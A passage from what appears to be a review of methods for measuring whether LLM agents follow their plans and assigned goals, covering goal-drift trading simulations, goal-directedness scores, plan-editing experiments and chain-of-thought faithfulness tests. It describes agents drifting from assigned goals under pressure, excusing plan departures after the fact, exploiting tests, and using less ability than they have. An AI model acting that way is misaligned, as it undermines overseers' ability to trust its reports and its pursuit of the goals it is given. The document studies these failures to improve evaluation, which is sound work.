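| | Gemma | 1.000 | 100% | 55.0% |
| Subgoals | DeepSeek | 0.812 | 37.1% | 84.0% |
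| | Qwen | 0.793 | 30.3% | 71.4% |
| | Gemma | 0.845 | 41.3% | 60.0% |

With replanning, the agents completed every planned step in every run, yet they failed between a third and nearly half of the tasks. For each model, the average number of steps planned was identical to the number completed (4.070 for both with DeepSeek, for example). This suggests that the count included only steps that survived revision, in which case a score below 1 was hardly possible. The fixed-plan executor could not drop steps by revising its plan, and its score also fell whenever it ran out of actions. The difference in scores (1.000 with replanning, 0.864–0.930 without) is therefore poor evidence that replanning makes an agent more faithful to its plans.

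For all three models, the subgoal executor had the lowest adherence and the highest success rate of these executors. DeepSeek solved 84.0% of the tasks but finished its plan in only 37.1% of runs, so in at least 46.9% of runs it solved the task without finishing the plan. Its subgoal plans averaged 13 steps, compared with 4 for replanning, and many of the extra steps were probably unnecessary once the agent had found the object it was looking for. Cohen and Levesque's agent would also stop at that point, because it would have achieved its goal.

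### Making revisions checkable

Evaluators can prevent an agent from excusing a departure after the fact by recording when each revision occurs and scoring every action against the plan that existed when the agent chose it. If the agent edits the parser and only then writes "new plan: edit first, test afterwards", the edit still counts as a departure. This rule is easy to apply because the log already contains the order of events. It doesn't help if the agent writes the same revision just before the edit.

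A stricter rule is to accept a revision only if the agent names the observation that prompted it and that observation appears earlier in the log. "The month table has 'Sept' where the parser expects 'Sep'" would pass if the agent had already opened the table. The evaluator should look for the observation in what the environment returned, not in the agent's commentary, since judges often believe an agent's account of its own work. Even then, the observation may be true but irrelevant. An agent could note that the parser is longer than expected and use this to justify skipping the test. Someone still has to judge whether the observation is relevant to the plan, so the rule removes only some of the judgement it was meant to remove.

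Reporting adherence to both the first plan and the plan in force is a simple way to show where that judgement is needed:

| First plan | Plan in force | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent kept its plan and followed it |
| Low | High | The agent revised its plan and followed the revisions |
| Low | Low | The agent departed from the plan without revising it |
| High | Low | The agent announced a revision but went back to the first plan |

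The second row contains both sensible replanning and the loophole, so someone should check the reasons for each revision in those runs. The number of revisions also matters, because an agent that revises its plan ninety times in a hundred actions has almost no opportunity to depart from it, unlike one that revises it twice.

### A judge for replanning

Paglieri and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 mini to judge whether an agent's changes of plan were justified. The agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model they had trained first on 1,024 Crafter runs by the 70-billion-parameter model and then with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the game. At each step it could write a new plan or keep the old one. GPT-5 mini read the plans, actions and observations and answered two yes-or-no questions.

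The first question was whether the agent had completed its plan within 15 steps. The second was whether a new plan was justified. The judge was to answer yes if the agent had completed the previous plan, or if unexpected circumstances clearly motivated the new one, such as a new threat or low health, food or energy. Reinforcement learning raised the completion rate from 16% to 20% and the rate of justified replanning from 35% to 41%.

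Paglieri and colleagues describe the 41% as additional to the 20%, meaning the agent completed a fifth of its plans and appropriately abandoned another two fifths. But the second question also counts a new plan as justified when the agent has completed the old one. If the judge followed that wording, the two figures overlap. If nearly every completed plan led to a new one, about 21% of plans were replaced because of unexpected circumstances, compared with 19% before reinforcement learning. Replanning would then have improved by about 2 percentage points rather than 6, and most of the gain would come from completing more plans.

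The list of acceptable reasons may also be too generous. Food and energy run down steadily in Crafter, so an agent can often cite a foreseeable shortage to justify changing its plan. Researchers could test for this by inserting new plans at random moments in recorded runs and asking the judge whether they were justified. If the judge approved 30% of them, a 41% approval rate for the agent's own changes would be weak evidence that it changes plans at the right times.

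These results are still more informative than a completion rate alone, under which the other 80% of the plans would count as failures. They also show that an agent can do relatively well despite low adherence. The agent with a 20% completion rate earned more reward (0.387) than the 70B model did at any of the planning frequencies mentioned above (at most 0.379).

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

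Deciding whether a revision was sensible usually means asking whether it served the goal. Some researchers measure goal fidelity directly, without checking the agent's actions against a plan. This is difficult in ordinary tasks, where many actions could serve the same goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made the measurement easier with a simulation in which the agent manages a stock portfolio and its possible goals require opposite trades.

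The system prompt gives the agent one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In some runs, the agent then receives emails and news articles that encourage it to pursue another goal, such as maximizing profit, but never directly tell it to switch. In others, the system prompt tells the agent to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. The agent has to notice when the fund has reached that size, change what it buys, and sell the stocks that no longer fit its goal.

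Arike and colleagues call departures from the assigned goal *goal drift* and score two kinds separately. Let $\phi$ be the share of available money that the agent invests in stocks that fit its assigned goal. For drift through actions, they compare the evaluation run ($e$) with a baseline run ($b$), in which the agent has the same goal but there is no pressure or temporary goal:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

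If the agent invests 80% of its money in suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The baseline plays the same role as the base rate in an adherence study.

For drift through inaction, let $\psi$ be the share of the final portfolio that is still in stocks bought for the temporary goal:

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

The second score measures the failure of an agent that makes no new bad purchases but keeps its old ones. Suppose the agent returns to the emissions goal and puts all its new money into solar companies, but leaves 30% of the portfolio in oil stocks, compared with 5% in the baseline. It scores 0 for actions and 0.25 for inaction. Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved roughly like this when it had to switch goals. Its action score stayed near zero, while its inaction score rose with the length of the temporary phase. The four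 models tested consistently scored higher for inaction than for actions.

Setting negative differences to zero biases the score slightly upward. If an agent invests 10 points less than its baseline in half of the pairs of runs and 10 points more in the other half, it has no overall tendency to drift, but its average score is 0.05. Very low scores are therefore weak evidence of drift. The bias doesn't affect the main results, which involve much larger differences.

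Agents told simply to maximize profit had action scores from 0.51 to 0.93 when pressured to care about emissions. With the goals reversed, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Every model drifted substantially less when the prompt added that the assigned goal was its only one and that it should completely ignore the other. Surprisingly, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most under the simple profit prompt, with scores above 0.9. They may have interpreted the prompt as an employee would, as a goal that leaves some room for the concerns of the fund's stakeholders. If so, the drift score partly measures how agents interpret incomplete instructions.

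Switching goals was harder for most of the models, even with the more explicit prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through actions in all 240 runs that involved a switch, including some with temporary phases of more than 90,000 tokens. It showed only slight drift through inaction.

An agent under pressure can keep its assigned goal by repeating its earlier trades, but an agent that has to switch goals must trade differently. Arike and colleagues therefore suspected that agents drifted largely because they copied patterns in their own history. When they replaced the temporary phase with one long message of a repeated word-fragment, drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instructions doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past responses with random strings,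 drift rose with the number of those responses. They consider this only suggestive, because most of the correlations between this test and the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The result is still a good reason to prefer tests that require a change of behaviour, since an agent can otherwise score perfectly by repeating itself.

The agents also had to state the goal they were following at the end of each run. Their answers largely agreed with their trades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. This suggests that asking an agent about its goal can reveal drift, but the agents answered after trading and could have inferred the goal from their own record. Asking them halfway through would better test whether stated goals help predict what an agent does next.

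### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used a score that can return to zero if the agent recovers:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{aligned}_t - \text{misaligned}_t}{\text{total}_t}\right)$$

Here "aligned" and "misaligned" are the amounts invested at time $t$ in stocks that fit the assigned goal and in stocks that don't. When all the money is invested, the score is the misaligned share. Money left in cash counts half as much as money in misaligned stocks, so an agent with 60% in aligned stocks and 40% in cash scores 0.2.

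Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models scored zero for drift through 30 steps of pressure. GPT-4o mini, which Menon and colleagues included for comparison, still drifted. They then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Every model took over the same GPT-4o mini run, so the exact ranking might change with a different history.

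Recovery was harder when the history also included a temporary goal. With a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero within ten steps of taking over. Most of the other models recognized the new goal and invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. Arike and colleagues had found the same failure in earlier models.

Menon and colleagues count this as drift because their prompt explicitly requires the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already holds. GPT-5 mini consistently followed the goal perfectly with this prompt, but not when they removed the requirement. The other models' scores changed less. Some apparent drift is therefore a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction can prevent, but misunderstanding doesn't explain why other models kept their old stocks even when the prompt was explicit.

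An agent's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, the researchers changed the goal by editing the original system prompt after 15 steps, without telling the agent. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched. It is debatable whether keeping the old goal was a failure, because the edited prompt conflicted with the record of the agent's earlier work and nothing in the conversation explained the discrepancy.

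Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the agent sets the order of a patient queue. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the competing pressure was to treat the most severely ill first. Most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. However, an agent with high drift in this simulation might well be behaving better, because goal fidelity measures how closely an agent follows its assigned goal, not whether that goal is good.

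### Separating inability from lack of pursuit

An agent may serve its goal badly because it isn't trying hard enough or because the task is beyond it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing an agent's performance with what its measured abilities would allow. They define goal-directedness as

$$GD = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_0]}{E[R_c] - E[R_0]}$$

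where $E[R_\pi]$ is the agent's average result, $E[R_0]$ is the average result of acting at random, and $E[R_c]$ is the result to expect if the agent made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that it did, and 0 means that it performed no better than chance. (They use the same letters as Arike and colleagues, but here a high score is good.)

In the simplest task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has random error. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers give it a separate task in which it only estimates one block's height. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size as the model's and picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The average height of the simulated towers is $E[R_c]$.

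Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. The three possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm, so choosing at random gives 16 cm on average. Two invented agents both build towers that average 17 cm:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average tower built | 17.0 cm | 17.0 cm |
| Expected with full use of its ability | 17.8 cm | 17.0 cm |
| Goal-directedness | (17.0 − 16.0) / (17.8 − 16.0) = 0.56 | (17.0 − 16.0) / (17.0 − 16.0) = 1.00 |

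Agents A and B would get the same ordinary performance score. But agent A can measure well and didn't when it mattered, while agent B did as well as its measuring ability allowed. Better instructions might help agent A, whereas agent B needs to get better at measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models available in early 2025 on this task and three others. Most scored below 1 for goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, which was the clearest sign of unused ability. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, then continued without them. Evaluators who compare a model's text with its actions would want to catch this, but they would have to decide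 whether "should probably" is a commitment, whereas they can score goal-directedness from the tower alone.

A high score can still be misleading. If agent B can measure carefully but doesn't in either task, the test will underestimate its ability and rate it as fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a small, isolated task needs less goal-directedness than a large one. They find this plausible, and the higher number of measurements in the isolated task supports it. But comparing the two tasks can't detect an agent that holds back equally in both.

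The score is also unstable for weak agents because the denominator is small. If an agent's abilities would get it to 16.2 cm and it happens to average 16.3 cm, its score is 1.5. The method requires a task that the agent can see how to break into parts, since otherwise a low score could reflect a failure to put the parts together.

The same approach could clarify the results on goal drift. Menon and colleagues argue that failing to sell old stocks is drift because the models recovered perfectly in other settings, from which they informally infer that the models were able to sell. A direct test would give each model the same portfolio and goal with no trading history. If a model sold the unsuitable stocks, it evidently understood the task and could do it, so its failure in the full simulation would have to come from the history. If it didn't sell them, the drift score would mostly be measuring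 something other than drift.

### Several goals, vague goals and unintended routes

To use any of these measures, an evaluator must know which goal should count. Menon and colleagues tested conflicting instructions by telling the agent in the system prompt to maximize profit and in the next message to minimize emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. The researchers scored the agents against the system prompt, which is reasonable when developers set limits that users may not override. But the agents that followed the user were also following an instruction, so a low score here shows whose instruction the agent put first, and calling it a failure to pursue goals would be misleading.

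Some competing goals never appear in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, so an agent that stops measuring early could be trading accuracy for speed. Encouraging the agent to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but they were still well below what it was capable of building. If the agent is making such a trade-off, then, the encouragement didn't eliminate it. A similar trade-off could explain why GPT-5 mini tends to skip reproducing easy bugs.

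A second influence on an agent can also go unnoticed when it doesn't hinder progress towards the goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. One version had a key but no door to open. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. In another version, two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Every step along either route counts as optimal, so a score based on progress towards the goal would miss this preference. Arghal and colleagues found it because they had built grids in which the key had no use.

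Fidelity is harder to measure when the goal is vague. Arghal and colleagues cite an argument by Rajcic and Søgaard that measures based on behaviour work less well when goals are coarse or underspecified. Suppose a user asks an agent to "make the date parser more robust". One agent adds support for ten new formats, another makes the parser reject ambiguous dates, and a third only adds tests. All three could be serving the goal, so their scores will depend on what the evaluator took "robust" to mean. A partial solution is to have several people write down what would count as success before they see any runs. If their criteria disagree, a precise fidelity score would just reflect the choice of evaluator.

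Even when the goal is clear, a good result doesn't show that the agent reached it in the intended way. Oota and colleagues note that an agent can succeed through memorization or chance. It can also exploit the test, like the agent whose edit works only for the date being tested. Everitt and colleagues interpret a score above 1 on their formula as a misjudgement of the agent's abilities, because the agent has done better than its results on the separate tasks would suggest. It may not have relied on those abilities at all. For example, an agent that found the true block heights in a file could build the tallest tower every time without measuring anything. A score clearly above 1 is therefore a good reason to read the log. However, a weak agent could use the same shortcut in only some of its runs and finish close to 1, so the score wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

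## Changing the plan an agent is given

The simplest experiments on plan dependence change an instructed plan, because a developer can rewrite part of the prompt and leave everything else alone.

### Excess adherence

A researcher runs the agent repeatedly with a plan $p$, with an altered plan $p'$, and with no plan, keeping the task, model, harness and tools the same. The researcher then checks whether the distribution of actions changes.

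For a single step $s$, a simple estimate of the plan's effect is its *excess adherence*:

$$E(s) = P(s \text{ occurs} \mid \text{plan lists } s) - P(s \text{ occurs} \mid \text{no plan})$$

Suppose an agent writes a failing test in 70% of runs whose plan lists that step and in 65% of runs without a plan. Its raw adherence on this step is 70%, but the plan raises the rate by only 5 percentage points.

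An effect this small is hard to detect. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −8 to +18 points. A researcher would need roughly 1,400 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, though using the same tasks in both conditions can reduce that number.

The result also depends on the comparison used. Deleting the whole plan removes every step, along with any benefit of having a plan at all. Deleting only the test-writing step better isolates that step's effect, but a plan that goes straight from reading to editing may discourage the agent from testing.

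### Eight versions of a bug-fixing plan

Liu and colleagues made both comparisons and several others. They used SWE-agent, a harness for bug-fixing agents that normally includes the standard plan in its system prompt, and ran each model with that plan and seven alternatives:

| Change to the standard plan | Phases carried out | Success compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan removed | Devstral-small mostly kept all four phases. GPT-5 mini often left out reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. | Slightly lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, substantially lower for the DeepSeek models, especially R1 |
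| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs. The DeepSeek models rarely did. | Lower for all, especially R1 |
| Validation removed | Some validation remained. | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3, very low for R1 |
| Runs of existing tests added at the start and end | GPT-5 mini ran them at both points. Devstral-small ran the first set after navigating. DeepSeek-V3 missed many phases. | Almost unchanged for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, lower for DeepSeek-V3, very low for R1 |
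| Summary of changes added at the end | Little else changed, except for R1. | Almost unchanged, except for a large drop for R1 |
| Patching moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often patched straight after navigating. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. | 196 bugs fixed instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3, moderately lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. | Higher for all |

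The agents followed much of the standard plan even when nobody had given it to them, so excess adherence would be more informative here than raw adherence. But Liu and colleagues present the phases mostly as flow diagrams, without the rates needed to calculate excess adherence.

Liu and colleagues' clearest evidence that a plan changed the agents' actions comes from removing only the reproduction phase from the plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently with this shorter plan than with no plan. The shorter plan didn't forbid reproduction, but leaving it out was apparently enough to discourage it. Both models also fixed notably fewer bugs with the shorter plan, whereas removing the whole plan did little harm. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than none, which seems right for these two models.

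Including a phase in the plan sometimes had very little effect. With reproduction removed, DeepSeek-V3's plan had three phases, which were navigation, patching and validation. Its successful runs contained 67% of these phases on average, the same share as if it had only navigated and patched. Since a fix nearly always requires both, DeepSeek-V3 must have almost never written new tests to validate its successful patches, although its plan included that step.

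DeepSeek-V3 seemed to follow the reordered plan and Devstral-small seemed not to, but both may have acted as they would have without it. Even when given no plan, DeepSeek-V3 usually goes straight from navigating to patching, and Devstral-small usually reproduces the bug first.

The order score doesn't show whether the agent followed the changed plan. Devstral-small's successful runs averaged 0.75, the score for a run that keeps the old order. If the labelling rule was the same as for the standard plan, a run that followed the new plan would also get 0.75, because a test written after the patch would count as validation and the run would have no reproduction step.

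Adding a summary step to the plan provides better evidence of obedience. Ignoring the new step would have lowered an agent's overall compliance by more than a tenth, but compliance hardly changed for any model except DeepSeek-R1. The other three therefore probably wrote the summary in most runs. DeepSeek-V3 probably would not have done so without the instruction, because it rarely did anything outside the standard plan.

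Reminding agents of the plan raised success for all four models but compliance for only one, so the reminders must have helped the other three in a way the compliance score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders stop agents from wandering off, for example into unrelated directories. Repeating the bug report every five steps, without the plan, would show whether the plan itself matters or any reminder of the task would work as well.

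### Run-to-run variation and malformed tool calls

Liu and colleagues ran each model three times with the standard plan to see how much results vary by chance. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome all three times on 401 of the 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. These figures imply that two runs with the same plan would have different outcomes on 13% to 28% of bugs, depending on the model.

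Inconsistent outcomes under the standard plan account for many of the plan's apparent effects. Without a plan, the four models fixed a combined 96 bugs that they had not fixed with the standard one. Only 31 remained when the researchers restricted the comparison to bugs with consistent outcomes under the standard plan, and 16 of those were Devstral-small's.

Even some of the 31 may be due to chance. The total of 21,120 trajectories is consistent with running each of four models ten times on each of the 528 bugs in the two benchmarks, three times with the standard plan and once with each alternative. If so, a single lucky run could count as a consistent difference. For example, if an agent fixes a certain bug 20% of the time whatever its plan, it has a 51% chance of failing all three standard runs and a 20% chance of succeeding in the one run without a plan. About 10% of such bugs would therefore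 seem fixable only without the plan.

DeepSeek-R1 failed in a different way, by writing tool calls as ordinary text instead of in the format the harness required. This happened on 349 bugs with reproduction removed from the plan and on 413 bugs (83%) with a summary added. The harness ended these runs after repeated errors. The same failures were common in the settings that removed validation or added existing tests.

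These runs can't show much about plan dependence, because many ended before the agent could follow the plan. When validation was removed, R1's unsuccessful runs contained on average only 20% of the planned phases, less than one phase out of three. The summary was supposed to come at the end, so its content is unlikely to have caused failures this early.

Malformed calls may also explain part of R1's large drop in success when the whole plan was removed, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many occurred in this setting. A useful control would be to reword the standard plan without changing its meaning and see whether R1's success still dropped.

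### Memorized fixes and the harder benchmark

Models may have seen some of the benchmark's bugs, or their fixes, during training. Liu and colleagues found a pattern in the bugs that agents fixed only without a plan. With the standard plan, the agent wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then repeatedly changed the code without getting the test to pass. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. It may have remembered the fix, in which case the plan interfered with recall. The results would then understate how useful the standard plan is for new bugs.

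Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro to check for this problem, but they kept only the 31 of its 266 Python bugs that at least one model had fixed with the standard plan. Some of those fixes were probably lucky, and no bugs were selected for being fixed with another plan. The selection therefore favours the standard plan, which makes comparisons of success difficult to interpret.

The phases on SWE-bench Pro are more informative. Most agents still skipped reproducing the bug, so they scored relatively well when the plan also left that step out. Their habits evidently carried over to bugs they were less likely to have memorized.

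These experiments also used models well behind the current best. DeepSeek-V3 fixed 38% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs with the standard plan. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reported that Claude Opus 5 fixed 97–98% of the bugs in the two easiest categories, which take a person up to an hour each. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. A better plan can hardly improve a success rate that high, so experiments with newer models would need harder tasks or a direct measure of the agent's actions.

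### Why success is a poor substitute for actions

Changing an agent's prompt can alter its actions with little effect on whether it succeeds. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) changed a bug-fixing prompt to encourage two models to write new test files and to stop two others from doing so. Among the tasks where test writing changed as intended, 78.5% to 90.2% had the same outcome as before.

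The outcome therefore changed on about 10% to 21% of these tasks. For Liu and colleagues' models, it changed on a similar share, 13% to 28%, when the plan stayed the same, although the models and harnesses differ. Someone who looked only at success could easily have missed that the agents were following the new instruction. The agents could still run existing tests or quick checks, so the experiment doesn't show that testing in general is unimportant.

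A plan can also improve success without the agent following its steps. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), an agent tries to fix a bug, condenses that attempt into a plan, and tries again with the plan in its context. This raised success rates, but the plan contained information from the first attempt, such as the limitations of the earlier fix, which an agent could use while ignoring the order of the steps. To isolate the effect of the steps, a researcher would have to include the same information in both versions of the plan.

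### Plans enforced by software

Oota and colleagues compared agents with no plan, agents that were given their own plan as text, and agents whose plan was enforced by software. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The fixed-plan and subgoal executors make one attempt per task. The search executor writes several competing plans, runs each from the beginning, and has a judge choose the best attempt.

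| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan as text | Fixed plan | Subgoals | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| | Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| | Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| | Qwen | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| | Gemma | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
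| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| | Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| | Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 21.1 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| | Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

Having the plan as text made little difference to success. It was better than no plan in six of the twelve rows and worse in the other six, with an average gain of less than one point.

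The gains from software control were often much larger. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48.0% with the plan as text to 84.0% with subgoals and 91.8% with search. Some of the search executor's advantage comes from its extra attempts, so Oota and colleagues also ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge pick an attempt. This raised DeepSeek's success rate from 44.0% to 52.6%. The rate was still only 60.0% when a task counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded.

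In other cases, extra attempts explain more of the gain. Qwen solved 75.8% of ALFWorld tasks in at least one of three attempts without a plan, close to the 79.6% it solved with search. On SWE-bench Verified, both models tested did slightly better with three attempts and a judge than with search.

Extra attempts can't explain the subgoal executor's results, but the executor changes more than whether the agent follows its plan. It also assigns parts of the task to separate workers and generally uses more model calls and text. The fixed-plan executor comes closer to testing enforcement alone. Compared with giving DeepSeek the plan as text, it raised DeepSeek's success by 7.6 points on ALFWorld but lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. DeepSeek's average success over the four benchmarks did not improve.

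Gemma gained 36 points from the fixed-plan executor on ALFWorld. It solved only 11.2% of those tasks in an ordinary loop without a plan, so it may have had trouble with the loop itself. Or it may benefit from enforcement because it is bad at following plans on its own. These success rates can't distinguish the two explanations because they don't show which actions changed.

Oota and colleagues' existing runs could provide a base rate for whole plans if the runs without a plan were checked against the plans from the plan-as-text condition. With the plan as text, 27.4% of DeepSeek's runs on ALFWorld passed the verifier. If the base rate there were 20%, the excess adherence would be only 7.4 percentage points.

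### Plans that conflict with habit

Experiments that give an agent a plan in its prompt measure how closely it follows instructions, but they don't show whether it relies on a plan it wrote itself. A model trained to follow instructions might follow a developer's plan closely but make little use of its own earlier notes. Testing whether an agent relies on its own plan requires changing the text it wrote during a run.

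The absence of an effect is also hard to interpret. If an agent already takes a step in 98% of runs, giving it a plan that lists this step can raise that rate by at most 2 percentage points. The agent may be ignoring the plan, or it may follow almost any reasonable plan it is given.

A sharper test would use a plan that conflicts with the agent's habit but is equally sound. To fix the date parser, for example, an agent could sensibly begin by reading either the parser or its existing tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that its first action is distributed like this:

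| Plan | Reads the parser first | Reads the tests first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| Parser first | 94% | 6% |
| Tests first | 30% | 70% |

The two plans produce a difference of 64 points, so the agent's choice depends heavily on which plan it gets. This dependence doesn't show in the parser-first plan's excess adherence, which is only 4 points because that plan changed little.

The plans being compared have to be equally sound, because an agent that ignores a bad plan may be using good judgement. Liu and colleagues' reordered plan conflicted with Devstral-small's habit, but it also put patching the code before reproducing the bug, which many programmers would consider worse practice. Researchers could check that two plans are equally sound by enforcing each one with software and comparing success rates. They could also ask programmers to rate the plans without telling them which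 one matches the agent's habit.

The two plans should also be similar in length, wording and the information they contain, because DeepSeek-R1 reacted to minor changes. Researchers could then assign them at random over repeated runs of the same tasks. Including choices from late in the run as well as the start would help. If the two plans led to increasingly similar choices as the log grew, that would be direct evidence that a plan loses influence as the context fills up.

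## Editing the agent's own plan or reasoning during a run

An agent writes its own plan during the run, so a researcher who wants to edit the plan has to pause the run, change the text, and let the agent continue.

In the date parser example, the researcher would pause the agent just after it writes its four steps and save the conversation and the files. They might then start 50 runs from that point with the plan intact and 50 with the step "write a failing test" removed. All 100 runs share the same history up to the plan, so a consistent difference in the agent's later behavior must come from the edit.

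The edit also has to cover every copy of the plan. If the agent wrote "I should reproduce the bug first" before listing its steps, or saved the list in a to-do file, deleting that step from the list leaves the same idea elsewhere in its context.

Much of the research edits the reasoning before a single answer or action rather than a plan for a whole run. The basic edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short, inserted errors into it, and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut short, the model probably didn't need the missing part. If it stays the same after an error is inserted, the model either ignored the error or corrected it. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so a changed answer suggests that the model responded to the wording.

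### Contradicting an agent's first step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, describes the inserted-error test in the notation of causal inference. An agent answers a question by writing steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and then an answer $a$. The researcher replaces step $k$ with a contradictory step $s'_k$, which the notation expresses as $do(s_k = s'_k)$. The agent writes the remaining steps again and gives a new answer, $a^*$. Another model rates the similarity of the two answers, $S(a, a^*)$, from 0 to 1. The *causal sensitivity* of the answer is

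$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*)$$

so 0 means that the edit made no difference. A test counts as a violation if the edit was a strong contradiction and the similarity still exceeded a set threshold. The *violation density*, $\rho$, is the share of tests that are violations.

Khanzadeh tested an agent built on GPT-4o, reversing the logic of its first step each time:

| Questions | Mean $\phi$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
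| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one test, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate, but its answer had a similarity of 0.97 to its original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the model answers from memory and its written reasoning has little effect on the answer.

The exact rates are unreliable. The experiment supposedly covered 500 questions, but the overall violation density of 0.767 comes from only 30 reasoning traces. The table can't describe those 30, because rates of 92% and 96% would require at least 35 traces even without the mathematical questions. The difference between factual and mathematical questions is still plausible because it is so large.

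A bigger problem with the conclusion is that the score $\phi$ is close to 0 both when the agent ignores everything it has written and when it corrects the edited step in its later reasoning. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual view. An agent that writes "in fact, the evidence points to human activity" and then answers accordingly may be relying on its reasoning, though not on the edited step. The score also measures answers, which a model can often recall, whereas an agent fixing an unfamiliar parser has no remembered answer to return to.

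### Moving reasoning between decisions

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B's actions in a task where it had to cross a grid, collecting a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, reasoned at length, and moved in one of four directions.

The researchers took the start of the model's reasoning for one decision, B, and placed it after the prompt for another decision, A, where the model had chosen a different move. They then forced the model to choose immediately. On average, it gave B's move a probability of 60–67% and A's move 13–17%, even though the prompt showed A's grid.

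Transplanting the first 10%, 50% or 90% of B's reasoning gave similar results, which is odd because in ordinary runs the move that the model eventually made had an average probability of only 35% during the first tenth of the reasoning. Some of the early effect may come from preferences the model has before it reasons, since it strongly favoured "right" in some positions at the start. Forcing the model to choose a move on A's grid with no reasoning would show how much of B's 60–67% these preferences account for.

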